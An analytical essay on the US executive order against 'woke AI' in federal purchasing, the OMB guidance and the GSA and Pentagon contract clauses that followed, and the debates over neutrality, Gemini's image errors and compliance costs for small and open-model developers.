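The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* clearly refers to Gemini, without naming it, when it cites a major model that drew Vikings, popes and America's founders as the wrong race or sex. The order attributes these errors to training that put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. But Google never described its aim as a DEI requirement, and the fault very probably lay in prompt rewriting, not in how Google had trained the image model.

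Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

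Gemini's German soldiers may not have broken either principle. The first covers requests for factual information or analysis, and a request for a picture may not count as one. The second depends on what the developer intended, and on whether adding variety is an ideological judgement or a commercial one. The public evidence about Google does not settle that. A developer can also meet the second principle by disclosing information such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

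The order defines a language model by its ability to answer in natural language, so its main requirement doesn't cover a separate image generator. But Gemini used a language model to write the prompts for its image model, so the order might still have applied to that language model, the likely source of the fault.

A more important limit is that the order applies only to what the federal government buys. In it, Trump wrote that the government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold models work. Alan Rozenshtein gave the example in Lawfare of a company that sells a "Woke GPT" to the public and a different model to the government. Only the government's model would have to comply.

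### Turning principles into contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to ask anyone selling them a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

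An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters and bias tests. Such information would have helped to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2024. Vought asked agencies to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable". Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

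The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, found the principles difficult to enforce. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI complied. The June draft removed that qualification and required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

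More than 75 comments followed, many of them critical, and the GSA backed down. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency had mostly removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements from the final clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

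The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts in November, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. On 20 October its contracting office issued templates for enforcing the two principles and reminded staff that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Staff can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, so a company selling the same model to several agencies may have to meet different terms.

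### What a buyer may ask for

The case for the order is that a buyer may decide what it buys. Few people would object if an agency rejected a chatbot for inventing tax rules, and a chatbot that slants its answers toward one party is also a bad product for a public office. The government is a big enough customer to get documents that an ordinary user could not. Those documents matter most for subtle bias, which is the least likely to drive customers to a competitor.

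But neutrality is much harder to define in a contract than accuracy. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the GSA's changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject anything they decided was ideological.

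Climate change illustrates the difficulty. The accurate answer is that human activity is warming the planet, but an official could call a model's answer partisan for saying so, since the AI Action Plan treats climate change as a subject on which models may be biased. A developer could avoid the accusation by training the model to give both sides equal weight, but that would make the model less truthful. The order's two principles conflict here, and the order does not specify which takes priority.

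The order's own examples are not neutral. It names DEI as a dogma but no conservative equivalent, and it counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Brookings asked whether the order was an invitation to discriminate, and contrasted it with President Biden's earlier order, which warned that AI could deepen existing inequities. A developer who corrected Imagen 2's bias towards light-skinned people would make its pictures more accurate, but an unsympathetic official might see the correction as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which the order lists as a form of DEI.

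Government purchasing could also influence what companies offer everyone else. In principle a developer can keep a separate model for the government, as in Rozenshtein's example. That is cheap if the models differ only by a few lines in the system prompt, but expensive if the government's version needs separate training, so some developers would probably give all their customers the version that officials prefer. US law offers some protection against this. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt its position on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. The government can more easily defend rules about the product it buys than rules about what the seller says elsewhere, but the two are harder to separate when the same model serves both markets.

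Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, thought the final GSA clause still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the drafts had. Agencies could reduce the risk further by testing models for accuracy on the tasks they will be used for and asking to see any hidden instructions. They would lose little if they stopped looking for "ideological content", at least until the term is defined.

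### Palihapitiya's warning about compliance

In June 2026 Palihapitiya argued on All-In that leaders of the major AI labs had damaged public trust in AI, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google stood to gain. Malik (2026) reports in *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Frontier AI Labs Created A 'Total F\*\*\*ing Mess'* that Palihapitiya thought these companies could use the mistrust to persuade governments to demand identity checks, monitoring and audit trails. Only a few companies could meet such demands at scale, so smaller AI providers and cloud companies would struggle to compete.

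He was describing controls on who may use AI and how, but his reasoning partly applies to neutrality rules too, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose the documents, tests and legal advice for federal contracts cost a supplier $1 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.1% of federal sales for a company that makes $1 billion a year from them, and 20% for one that makes $5 million.

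OMB's minimum list should cost much less than that, since large parts of it are documents that developers often write anyway. The GSA clause is more demanding because it requires contractors to vet their subcontractors, report serious violations within 72 hours, and tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase a model's bias.

Open models had the most to lose from the June draft, which would have passed obligations down to publishers who had no dealings with the government and could not meet them. Nvidia said this would exclude open models from federal contracting, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause no longer requires contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Open-weight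 models, the kind that Palihapitiya expected to make proprietary ones worthless, did not get the same exemption.

Big companies disliked the draft too. Microsoft had concerns about the draft's treatment of open and third-party models. Palantir, a large defence contractor, asked the GSA to withdraw the draft, saying it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. This counts against the idea that large companies generally welcome compliance rules because such rules keep out smaller rivals, although a company can oppose a rule and still be better able than its competitors to comply with it.

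A rule limited to federal purchases is easier to reconcile with Palihapitiya's warning than the controls he described are, because a small company that cannot afford the paperwork can still sell to other customers. OMB's short list of documents seems compatible with his warning, but the June draft does not, because it would have required a small supplier to guarantee the neutrality of a model that another company had built.
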